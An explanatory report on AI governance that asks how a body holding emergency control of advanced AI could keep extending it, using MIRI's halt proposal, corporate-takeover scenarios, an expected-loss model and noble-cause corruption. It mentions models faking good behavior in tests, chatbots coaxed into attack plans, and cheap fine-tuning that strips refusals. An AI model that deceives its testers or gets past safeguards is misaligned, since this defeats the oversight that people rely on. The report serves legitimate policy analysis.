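# How fear of catastrophe can justify keeping emergency control of AI indefinitely

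## What emergency control of AI would be, and why it is supposed to end

Emergency control of AI is exceptional authority over the development or use of advanced AI. A society grants it to one body because of a danger, and intends it to be temporary. The *holder* is the body that has this authority, which may be a government, an international project or a company. The *handover* is the return of the authority to ordinary institutions, or its spread among several actors, and can happen all at once or in stages.

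Nobody has emergency control of AI today. But some people who study AI think someone will need it, or will end up with something close to it without anyone planning it. Some of the most detailed proposals assume that the holder will eventually give it up. The puzzle is how a holder who sincerely shares that assumption could keep concluding, year after year, that it is too soon.

### The dangers behind the proposals

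The main danger in these proposals is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and become able to overpower the people who built them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains the reason for concern. A modern AI model's behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than written by engineers. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in a situation unlike its training. Researchers disagree about how likely this is to end in disaster, but in a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

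A person with bad intentions can misuse a capable AI model even if the model remains under human control. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, the policy writer Kornbluh (2026) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office in which investigators posing as would-be attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Many researchers worry more about biological weapons, because these seem easier to make than to defend against.

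Competition between developers makes both problems harder to fix. A company that stops to test its models falls behind those that don't. The same is true of countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Pausing without the others therefore gains little time, which is the main reason for wanting a single authority whose decisions bind everybody.

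The worst outcome on this list is an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The *acute risk period* is the time when advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe and reliable protection is not yet in place. Emergency control is a proposal for getting through that period, so the reason for it ends once the protection exists.

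Power over the most capable AI could itself produce *permanent misrule*, a bad political order that nobody inside or outside it can correct any longer. That too would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would survive but lose most of its prospects. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) alongside takeover by AI, and they urge governments to prevent concentrations of power that would be hard to reverse. Emergency control meant to prevent one catastrophe can therefore cause another, and the size of that risk depends a good deal on who holds the power.

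### Three possible holders

**A national project.** A government could take over the leading AI companies or merge them into its own program, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, stop well short of public ownership, but want Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Adam Thierer opposes such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, always on the argument that something so powerful needs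 central management.

Barnett and Scher (2025), who fear AI more than Thierer does, raise a different objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They consider a US national project that races to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. They think the project would push ahead before anyone knew how to steer such systems, and would tempt rival powers to sabotage or war. MIRI's *Summary* of the work, from April 2026, adds that winning might not help, because the advanced models would sooner or later end up with the power that the government thought it had won.

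MIRI proposes an international project with two parts. The *off switch* is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity stop dangerous AI development if it chose to, including ways of finding and monitoring the specialized chips that training requires. The *halt* would use that switch to impose a global moratorium on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, until the field has good reason to be confident that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Part of the proposal's appeal is that a country could support the off switch before deciding whether to support the halt.

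Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, turn the halt into a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The agreement would limit the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips of the H100 class, together worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it creates less than the present course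 does, and that the political will for it does not exist.

Barnett and Scher rate the halt, the national project and two other scenarios on four dangers. In one of those two, light-touch regulation leaves most decisions to companies. In the other, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
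| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are two researchers' judgments, not measurements. The last column, "Bad lock-in", covers outcomes such as a stable global authoritarian regime. The researchers rate no scenario "Low" in that column, not even the one in the top row, which they favor. MIRI is more hopeful in the later summary, where the risk of lock-in seems relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, and more severe if a halt comes only after one party has gained a unilateral advantage.

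An international holder could also build advanced AI instead of forbidding it. The research group Forethought argues that if the first project to build very powerful AI might end up governing the world, it is safer for a coalition of democratic countries to share control of it, because the other members can oppose one that turns authoritarian. This is one reason for an international project, but Forethought does not argue that such a project is the best choice overall.

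**A leading company.** A company might come to hold emergency control because a government stopped everyone else's training and left one trusted developer running, or because the company pulled ahead of its competitors. Cotra (2026) examines the second possibility in *Could a company overpower nations?* The top few companies are within months of each other, but if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability. The only adequate defense against the leader's AI might then be the leader's own AI, in which case police and armed forces would depend on one firm.

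Cotra points out that the obvious remedy, keeping several companies level with each other, tightens the race and leaves less time for safety work. She prefers two rules, both verified by a third party. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and they would have to train models to obey the law and not the company.

Emergency control, in the sense used here, has to be granted. A lead of this kind becomes emergency control when a government or the public accepts the company's position as a temporary answer to a danger.

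### Why the holder is meant to give it back

Ordinary emergency powers operate inside a state whose courts, legislature, army or voters may be able to end them. A holder of advanced AI might face no such check. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive work, must decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then effectively be a world government.

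Such a project might still give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but in the note's words, "that would be the project's choice". If nobody outside the project can compel a handover, whether one happens depends on how the people inside reason about it.

Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and the scenario needs AI progress to be very fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. Outside checks also make it less likely. A government can seize a company that grows too powerful, so a private company is less likely to end up ruling than a national or international project. Foreign states could threaten war, or withhold parts of the chip supply chain, until a national project shared its models. An international project would face fewer outside checks than either, because the states most able to resist it might already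 be members. This is a problem for anyone who prefers an international project on the grounds that more people inside it can object.

Under the note's proposal, the arrangement would be explicitly interim. A binding agreement would require the members to renegotiate the project's governance after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once agreed to do. On this view, the first holder should not settle the permanent order, because designing good institutions for a world with superintelligence is very hard and people will do it better later, with more thought and with AI to help them.

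MIRI's halt would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. So would the ban on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people called for in late 2025. Under their statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, the ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be safe, and strong public support. A condition can keep the restriction in place for as long as the danger lasts, whereas a date can arrive while the danger is at its height. But somebody has to judge whether the condition holds, and the evidence may be poor. MIRI notes that current models have faked good behavior in tests, so a passing result does not prove that a model is safe.

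### The situation in December 2026

Full emergency control remains a proposal. In the United States, where the companies Cotra has in mind are based, the federal government can ask to see new models but does not decide who may train them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give federal agencies access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

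It is harder to say how voluntary this is in practice. The White House did not publish the framework that puts the order into effect, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats it as effectively a licensing system, though not a legal one. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

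In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

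Trump has said that the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets a president direct private industry, already allows the government to rein in AI threats. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that nobody had tried such tools on frontier models and that the act was due to expire in December. In November, defense officials reportedly considered using an emergency law to put Jensen Huang back in charge of the chipmaker Nvidia. The law gives a president no say over a private company's personnel, but one official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

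Kornbluh lists bills in Congress that would go further by banning AI systems from improving themselves in a runaway loop, requiring the largest developers to keep a working off switch, and having government-assigned testers check models before release. At the end of November these were still proposals. The federal AI testing center had a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. For now, the companies decide what to train, sell and keep in-house.

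### An imaginary Authority

No real holder of emergency control exists, so this report uses an invented one. Suppose that after a serious AI accident the major powers create a body called the Authority. Only the Authority may train the strongest models, but everyone else may use existing systems and train weaker ones. Its mandate runs for one year, and at the end of each year its directors must decide whether to extend it. An *extension* is a decision to keep emergency control for a further period. If the directors decline to extend, the handover begins. The Authority could be any of the three kinds of holder, and the example can change where the difference matters.

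The directors took the job because they sincerely feared a catastrophe. They do not want to rule, and they expect to step down. This differs from a planned seizure of power, in which someone uses the emergency as a pretext. Such plots are a real danger, and Cotra's rule that models must obey the law, backed by internal controls that stop any chief executive from secretly training them to break it, is a sensible defense against them. But the rule would not stop the Authority from keeping control, because its directors hide nothing and each extension is lawful.

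Extending the mandate can be the right decision. At the end of the first year, the Authority's researchers might still be unable to distinguish a safe model from one that only behaves well under testing. If the mandate lapsed then, a dozen developers would start training again, each afraid that the others would get ahead. Most people who accepted the original case for the Authority would want it to stay another year, and they would probably be right. In the second year, the directors would face the same decision, with somewhat better tests, stronger models, and the same fear of what happens if they are wrong.

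## The argument that any handover is reckless, step by step

The Authority's directors can defend each extension with the same short argument. They need no ambition or bad faith to make it, and a careful person could accept every step.

### Five premises and a conclusion

1. An existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss, and humanity would get no second chance.
2. Advanced AI could cause one, because reliable protection does not exist yet.
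3. Handing over now would make a catastrophe more likely than keeping control would.
4. Another year of control has costs, but people can recover from them, and the Authority can still hand over next year.
5. It is reckless to accept a higher chance of an irreversible loss in order to avoid costs that people can recover from.

Therefore the Authority should stay for another year. Unless the danger has gone by then, the same reasoning will hold next year too.

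The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason for thinking the loss so large, recounted in The New York Review of Books. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the deaths of the last 1% would end the entire human future. The philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that societies usually improve by working out what went wrong after a failure, but that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from the mistake.

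*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) gives the best support for the claim that a handover adds danger, although it is not about emergency control. Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognize because they are built from mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules. Superintelligence could uncover such recipes much sooner than human scientists would. Training one developer's model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't protect against another developer's model, and removing the refusals may cost very little. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.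 If the Authority handed over control to a dozen developers and eleven were careful, the twelfth developer's model could still lead to catastrophe.

Nielsen also gives what he considers the best skeptical reply. People have mostly let innovation go ahead and dealt with problems as they arose, as the Montreal Protocol did with the hole in the ozone layer. They could do so again by controlling the equipment that makes DNA, using police and intelligence agencies, and getting help from AI itself. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but not to last, because it requires AI to improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Experts can misjudge a sudden jump, as Admiral William Leahy did when he assured President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

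Experts disagree widely about how much danger a handover would add. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who agrees with them will find premise 3 obvious.

Premise 4 is harder to defend because it assumes that any harm from keeping control can be undone and that the handover will still be possible in a year. If control can turn into permanent misrule, both choices risk an irreversible loss. Premise 5 then gives no reason to prefer either choice, so the directors have to compare the two risks.

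### The handover comparison

The *handover comparison* is the weighing of the risks of handing over now against the risks and costs of one more period of control. For a period of one year, the Authority should extend if

**(*g* − *h*)*L* > *kM* + *c***

where

- *g* is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe after a handover;
- *h* is the yearly chance of one under the Authority's control, leaving aside misrule by the Authority itself;
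- *L* is how bad that catastrophe would be;
- *k* is the yearly chance that control becomes permanent misrule;
- *M* is how bad that misrule would be;
- *c* is the ordinary cost of a year of control, such as medicines that arrive later because few people can use the strongest models.

The left side is the expected loss that another year of control avoids, and the right side is the expected loss that it brings. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A company or government that gained the most power after a handover might also impose permanent misrule, so *g* should include that possibility.

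Suppose the directors put numbers to this. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them. Let *L* and *M* both be 100, in arbitrary units, and let *c* be 0.05, so that the loss from an ordinary year of control is one two-thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe. Let *g* be 0.5% and *h* be 0.2%. Another year of control then avoids an expected loss of 0.3% × 100, or 0.30. The expected loss it causes depends on *k*.

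| Yearly chance of permanent misrule (*k*) | Loss avoided | Loss brought | Better choice | Chance of permanent misrule over 30 extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 0.30 | 0.05 | Extend | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.15 | Extend | 3% |
| 0.25% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie | 7% |
| 0.4% | 0.30 | 0.45 | Hand over | 11% |

The Authority should stay if *k* is 0.1% but hand over if *k* is 0.4%, even though a handover would more than double the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes. The two values differ by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than anyone's uncertainty about *k*.

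The last column matters because the directors decide one year at a time. If *k* is 0.4%, each extension has a 99.6% chance of avoiding permanent misrule, which sounds safe, but 30 in a row have only about an 89% chance. When the other dangers during the Authority's control are included, the chance of some existential catastrophe over those 30 years is about 16.5%, compared with 14% if the Authority had handed over at the start. If *k* were 0.1%, the total chance over 30 years of control would be about 9%, so keeping control would have been safer.

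Directors who point out that a catastrophe is still possible have therefore shown only that *g* is above zero. To justify an extension, they must also show that *g* is higher than *h*, which may not be true, since the Authority could lose control of its own models or let a thief copy them. Then they must show that the gap is large enough to outweigh *k* and *c*.

Waiting until the danger is zero would mean waiting forever. *What is existential security*, an essay on Ord's book about existential risk, quotes Ord's view that zero risk "would be an impossible target" and that pursuing it could backfire. Ord cares more about whether the risk falls over time. If it stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last about 100 more centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The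 essay adds that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were extremely small. A holder could reasonably wait for a risk that is low and falling. But the same arithmetic applies to misrule, and a *k* that stays at 0.4% is too high to accept for long.

The top row of the table expresses premise 4 in numbers. With *k* left out, a gap of more than 0.05 percentage points between *g* and *h* justifies another year, and the gap will nearly always be that large if a handover adds any real danger. Every extension therefore looks right, whether in the first year or the thirtieth. Directors can make this mistake without lying, simply by feeling sure of their own good intentions.

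### When the loss is enormous and the chance is small

Fear of catastrophe gets much of its force from the size of *L*, so it is natural to think that a larger *L* makes the case for staying stronger. If permanent misrule is equally bad, it hardly does. Setting *M* equal to *L* and dividing both sides of the comparison by *L* gives

***g* − *h* > *k* + *c*/*L***

As *L* grows, *c*/*L* approaches zero, and the decision depends on whether *g* − *h* is larger than *k*. If the Authority's directors decided that both catastrophes were a million times worse than they had thought, the tie in the table would move only from *k* = 0.25% to about *k* = 0.30%, so small differences in probability would still determine the decision.

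People disagree about whether permanent misrule is as bad as extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with "little or no value". The physicist Arthur Compton judged extinction to be worse. When Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. On his view, *L* is larger than *M*, which lowers the bar for staying in control. But Compton was comparing extinction with a tyranny that might eventually have fallen, not with permanent misrule.

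Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Compton's remark as an extreme position and give an example in which only the probabilities affect the decision. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or put America at its mercy. A government that cares above all about its own survival counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it compares 10% with 20% and builds, despite the threat to humanity.

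Their paper's main argument is that this race defeats its own purpose. Those who favor racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it could overpower any foreign army, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A project that moved fast and in secret to stay ahead of its rivals would leave little time to prevent one.

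The same logic applies to the Authority. At the end of the second year, its directors might report that the newest models could disable a country's defenses in an afternoon, and that nobody else should have them. That is a reason to fear a handover, but the Authority already has these models in its own data centers. The same facts therefore raise both *g* and *k*, and directors who update only *g* will conclude that every advance in AI is another reason to stay in control.

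Some people would not weigh the probabilities at all. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond. Suskind called this the *one percent doctrine*. It gives small risks far more weight than the handover comparison does, which counts a 1% chance of a loss as a hundredth of the loss itself. The doctrine also fails to support the Authority if the directors apply it to both choices. At a *k* of 0.4%, three more years of control carry a just over 1% chance of permanent misrule, so the directors would have to treat disaster as certain whether they kept control or handed it over.

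People who calculate the risks can reach nearly the same conclusion if they count only one of the two catastrophes and assume it is large enough. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* when it lets a tiny chance of a huge enough loss outweigh any ordinary loss, however certain. A Slate Star Codex review of Ord's book considers whether "the crushing weight of the future" might overwhelm all other considerations. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, describes an influential school of thought in which avoiding such a catastrophe is an overwhelming moral duty that can call for "exceptional actions". It also asks how researchers can ensure that nobody uses the catastrophes they study to justify dangerous acts.

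In a 2008 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan calculates that exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death has an expected cost of $70 billion, at $10 million a life. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000. Caplan still thinks no sensible person would lose sleep over the risk. One reader objected that the $70 billion leaves out a future that might last billions of years, which the death of civilization would also prevent. Including that future leaves the figure with no obvious upper limit, which makes Caplan's lack of worry harder to justify by arithmetic alone.

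A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any chance below some threshold, but whether a chance falls below it depends on how long a period the Authority's directors consider. If they ignored every yearly chance under 1%, they would ignore *g*, *h* and *k*. Only the ordinary drawbacks of control would remain, and they would hand over immediately. Over 30 years, though, the same numbers add up to a 14% chance of catastrophe after a handover and an 11% chance of permanent misrule without one, neither of which is negligible. An annual vote makes it easy to consider only a year.

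Nobody can measure the probabilities in the Authority's case, which is a bigger problem than their being small. Ord explained to Fitch that measuring a 1% chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, about ten of which would end badly. No such trials exist for an existential catastrophe, so people have to reason from whatever evidence they have. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously before anyone can prove it, but it also means that two sincere people can look at the same evidence and end up in different rows of the table.

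### Waiting to keep the choice open

The best defense of the Authority is that one more year of control might lead to a much safer handover, even if that year looks slightly worse in the handover comparison. Researchers would learn more about the danger, and the bodies that will take over would have time to prepare. The Authority can carry out a postponed handover later, but nobody can recall every copy of a powerful model once developers publish it.

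This argument is serious and can reverse the answer. When *k* is 0.4%, one more year of control adds a net 0.15 to expected loss. But suppose a year of hard work would permanently lower *g*, the yearly danger after a handover, from 0.5% to 0.4%. Expected loss would then fall by 0.10 in every year after the handover, which would outweigh the added 0.15 within two years, so the directors would be right to extend control. If *g* would still be 0.5% at the end of the year, the extra year would only add the 0.15, as would each further year like it.

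*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the same trade-off mathematically for a pause in AI development. During a pause, developers stop taking new and dangerous steps, but existing systems still pose some danger, *w* per month. Safety researchers keep learning, which reduces all later dangers by a fraction *m* per month. If *A* is the total danger still ahead, a short pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only when *mA* is greater than *w*. In one worked case, a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If researchers learn nothing, *m* is zero, and every month of waiting only adds danger. Under emergency control, that danger also includes the chance of permanent misrule.

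The danger might also lie mostly in the handover itself, for example in the first chaotic months when a dozen developers start training again. In that case, waiting only postpones the danger unless the Authority uses the time to make those months less chaotic.

So the directors need to know what would bring *g* down, and Katzke and Futerman suggest one answer. They think an AI race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back, provided it believes the other will too, because a race is so dangerous even for the winner. This differs from the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. An inspection system can give each side the belief it needs, and it doesn't have to be perfect, because both sides have so much to lose. The largest data centers are hard to hide, though Katzke and Futerman admit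 that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to do it with much less computing power. On this account, a year spent building an inspection system could make a handover considerably safer.

Nielsen would expect less from a year spent only on making the Authority's own models safe. If the threat is a cheap recipe that any careless developer's model could reveal, a safe model at the Authority does not reduce that threat. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences or building better defenses against disease might do more.

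The second condition is that a handover must stay possible, and waiting can make it harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, including agreements to share power once AI has matched human ability, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive. That seems plausible, since governments have more reason to agree to share power while they don't yet know whether they will end up strong or weak. The possible successors may also get weaker. If only the Authority may train the strongest models, after ten years only its staff will know how. A university or a rival laboratory would be less ready to take over than it was at the start, so waiting would have raised *g* when it was supposed to lower it.

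Postponing a handover also leaves the decision to whoever is in charge later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticizes a related idea, that preventing extinction is valuable because it lets later generations decide what to do with the future. The essay argues that hardly anyone worries mainly about a future run by careful, well-meaning people, and that the main worry is a future that goes badly wrong and leaves the wrong people with the options. The Authority's directors may be right to trust themselves with next year's decision, but by the tenth extension some of them will have retired, and people they have never met will make the choice they kept open.

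### How likely is permanent misrule?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for strong global control. His *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea behind Nielsen's recipes for ruin, holds that continued invention will at some point produce a technology that devastates civilization by default, unless societies become much better at preventing its use. Bostrom argues that reliable protection against the full range of such technologies would require policing in every country good enough to stop any individual or small group in time, and global governance strong enough to bind every state.

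*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that on this reasoning even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh political liberty. The essay quotes Bostrom's remark that it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to set up continuous surveillance of its citizens. Bostrom was writing about an extreme case, in which a biological technology would let one person kill billions. He also offers the argument as one reason for stronger governance, not as a final judgment, and accepts that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

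Protection may not require a single body with exceptional authority. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that a "world system of governance" would significantly reduce the risk of extinction, and defines that as institutions and norms that settle disputes, build trust and reduce competition between great powers, none of which requires such a body. If shared institutions could reduce the danger after a handover, the world would get much of the safety that the Authority offers with less of the risk.

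Caplan thinks that unifying the world against a danger could be worse than the danger. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) explains why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last. Stalin and Mao were secure in power even while millions starved, but such governments changed when the leader died and a less committed successor took over. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave laborers, Deng allowed private farming in China, and Gorbachev began modest reforms that he could not control. Senior officials had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, as North Korea did, but then it would stagnate and fall behind neighbors who might eventually remove it. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because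 there would be no other countries.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that this is guesswork. He also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *M* larger than *L*.

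Even so, these figures favor the Authority more than they first appear to. A 25% chance spread evenly over a thousand years is only about 0.03% a year. With a *k* that low and the other invented numbers unchanged, the Authority should extend. Caplan grants that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil". But he objects that people who predicted disaster have often been wrong, and that governments that declared total war on a problem often did more harm than the problem did. He is mainly disputing *g*, and his examples, such as campaigns against poverty, are weak evidence about AI.

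There are better reasons to think that *k* would be high for a holder of advanced AI. Caplan most feared technologies that would let a regime control its own succession, such as brain scans that could expose doubters in the ruling party. AI that watched officials and stayed loyal in carrying out orders could have the same effect. When Bostrom suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subdue the rest of the world, Caplan answered that modern communications would stop it from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Emergency control removes that safeguard, because the Authority exists to keep everyone else from catching up.

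Bostrom also suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than today's divided world does. Caplan agreed that any world government would probably begin democratically, but he feared what it might become once no free country remained outside it. The same concern applies to the imaginary Authority, which would also begin well.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is more reassuring. A regime that wanted to last would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate its foreign competitors and domestic opponents and prevent political and social change. The difficulty of doing all this is the best argument for a low *k*. Most would-be tyrants would fail at the first stage, but a holder of emergency control would start further along, with worldwide authority over the most powerful technology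 and a legal right to prevent competition in it.

In the interview with Fitch, Ord takes seriously both AI that people cannot control and permanent misrule, which he calls "a world in chains". He thinks current trends would not have to change much to make such misrule possible. He also warns that institutions that believe humanity must never fail, even once, might overreach in trying to protect it, and that people might not notice. The directors would have to allow for this risk in their estimate of *k*, which is a forecast of how they and their successors will behave with more power than anyone has had before.

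## How a good cause comes to excuse staying in power

The Authority's directors have to predict their own conduct to estimate *k*, the yearly chance that control becomes permanent misrule. They remember why they took the job, and they can easily treat their good intentions as evidence that they are not dangerous. This can lead to what researchers who study the police call *noble-cause corruption*, which means breaking rules or abusing authority for an end the person believes is good rather than for personal gain.

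### Officers who break the law to do good

In *Police Ethics*, Crank and Caldero (2000) wrote about a kind of police corruption other than bribery, in which officers break the law because they care so much about stopping criminals. They later defined the noble cause itself as a "moral commitment to make the world a safer place" (quoted in eCampusOntario's *Noble Cause Corruption*). Many people join the police because of this commitment. It becomes a problem when it matters more to them than the legal limits on how they may act on it.

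In one example from Caldero, Dailey and Withrow's 2018 edition of *Police Ethics*, an officer who suspects someone of dealing drugs phones in a tip while posing as an ordinary citizen, so that the police have grounds for a raid. In another, an officer lies under oath to jail someone with a long record of violence. Many officers are convinced that if they don't control their beat, no one will.

Bribery has declined greatly over the past century and the police have become more professional, so noble-cause corruption is not just a problem of bad departments. Caldero and colleagues argue that most departments pick recruits whose values already fit the noble cause. The Authority would probably also pick people who already believed in its cause, since those most afraid of a catastrophe would be the keenest to work there. Screening applicants for greed or ambition would not keep them out.

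Klockars (1980), in *The Dirty Harry Problem*, described the underlying dilemma two decades earlier. The name comes from a 1971 film in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to find a girl who is running out of air. The end is urgent and plainly good, and only a dirty means seems likely to achieve it. Klockars thought that nobody in this situation stays innocent, whether they use the dirty means or walk away. He thought it was dangerous to believe otherwise, because officers who do may turn cynical, or care so passionately that they use dirty means too readily. He therefore wanted to punish officers who use dirty means, even for an unquestionably good end, and any agency that endorses it.

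Researchers have described noble-cause corruption better than they have measured it. *The Noble Cause* (Crank, Flaherty and Giacomazzi, 2007) was the first systematic test of the idea, a survey of deputies at a sheriff's office in the western United States. Its twelve questions measured three attitudes rather than one, and the researchers found no link between these attitudes and crime. One survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that commitment to the cause need not rise and fall with the danger. It doesn't show how often committed officers break the law.

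### How one breach leads to another

Suppose the Authority's mandate requires it to show every safety test to outside inspectors within 30 days. In the third year, testers find that a new model can design a dangerous virus, and the directors worry that an inspector will leak the details.

The directors are certain of their goal, which is to prevent a catastrophe. The inspection rule now looks to them like an obstacle, written by people who never imagined such a result. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people avoid condemning their own conduct. They tell themselves that it serves a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. The directors withhold the report and call the delay a "security hold", which does look minor next to a leaked virus design.

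Nothing leaks, which seems to prove the directors right. But the next report would normally refer to the withheld one, so an analyst has to remove the reference, and a few more people have to know why. A year later the directors are holding back nine reports, some of which are merely embarrassing.

Secrets kept for a good cause get harder to admit as they grow. Police in the Australian state of Victoria secretly used Nicola Gobbo, a lawyer popular with organized crime figures, to inform on them. This jeopardized convictions linked to more than 1,000 people, and courts have since overturned some of them. The force fought in Australia's High Court to keep the arrangement secret, arguing that disclosure would endanger Gobbo's life. The danger was real, but the police had created it. The force later apologized, though it denied that this was noble-cause corruption.

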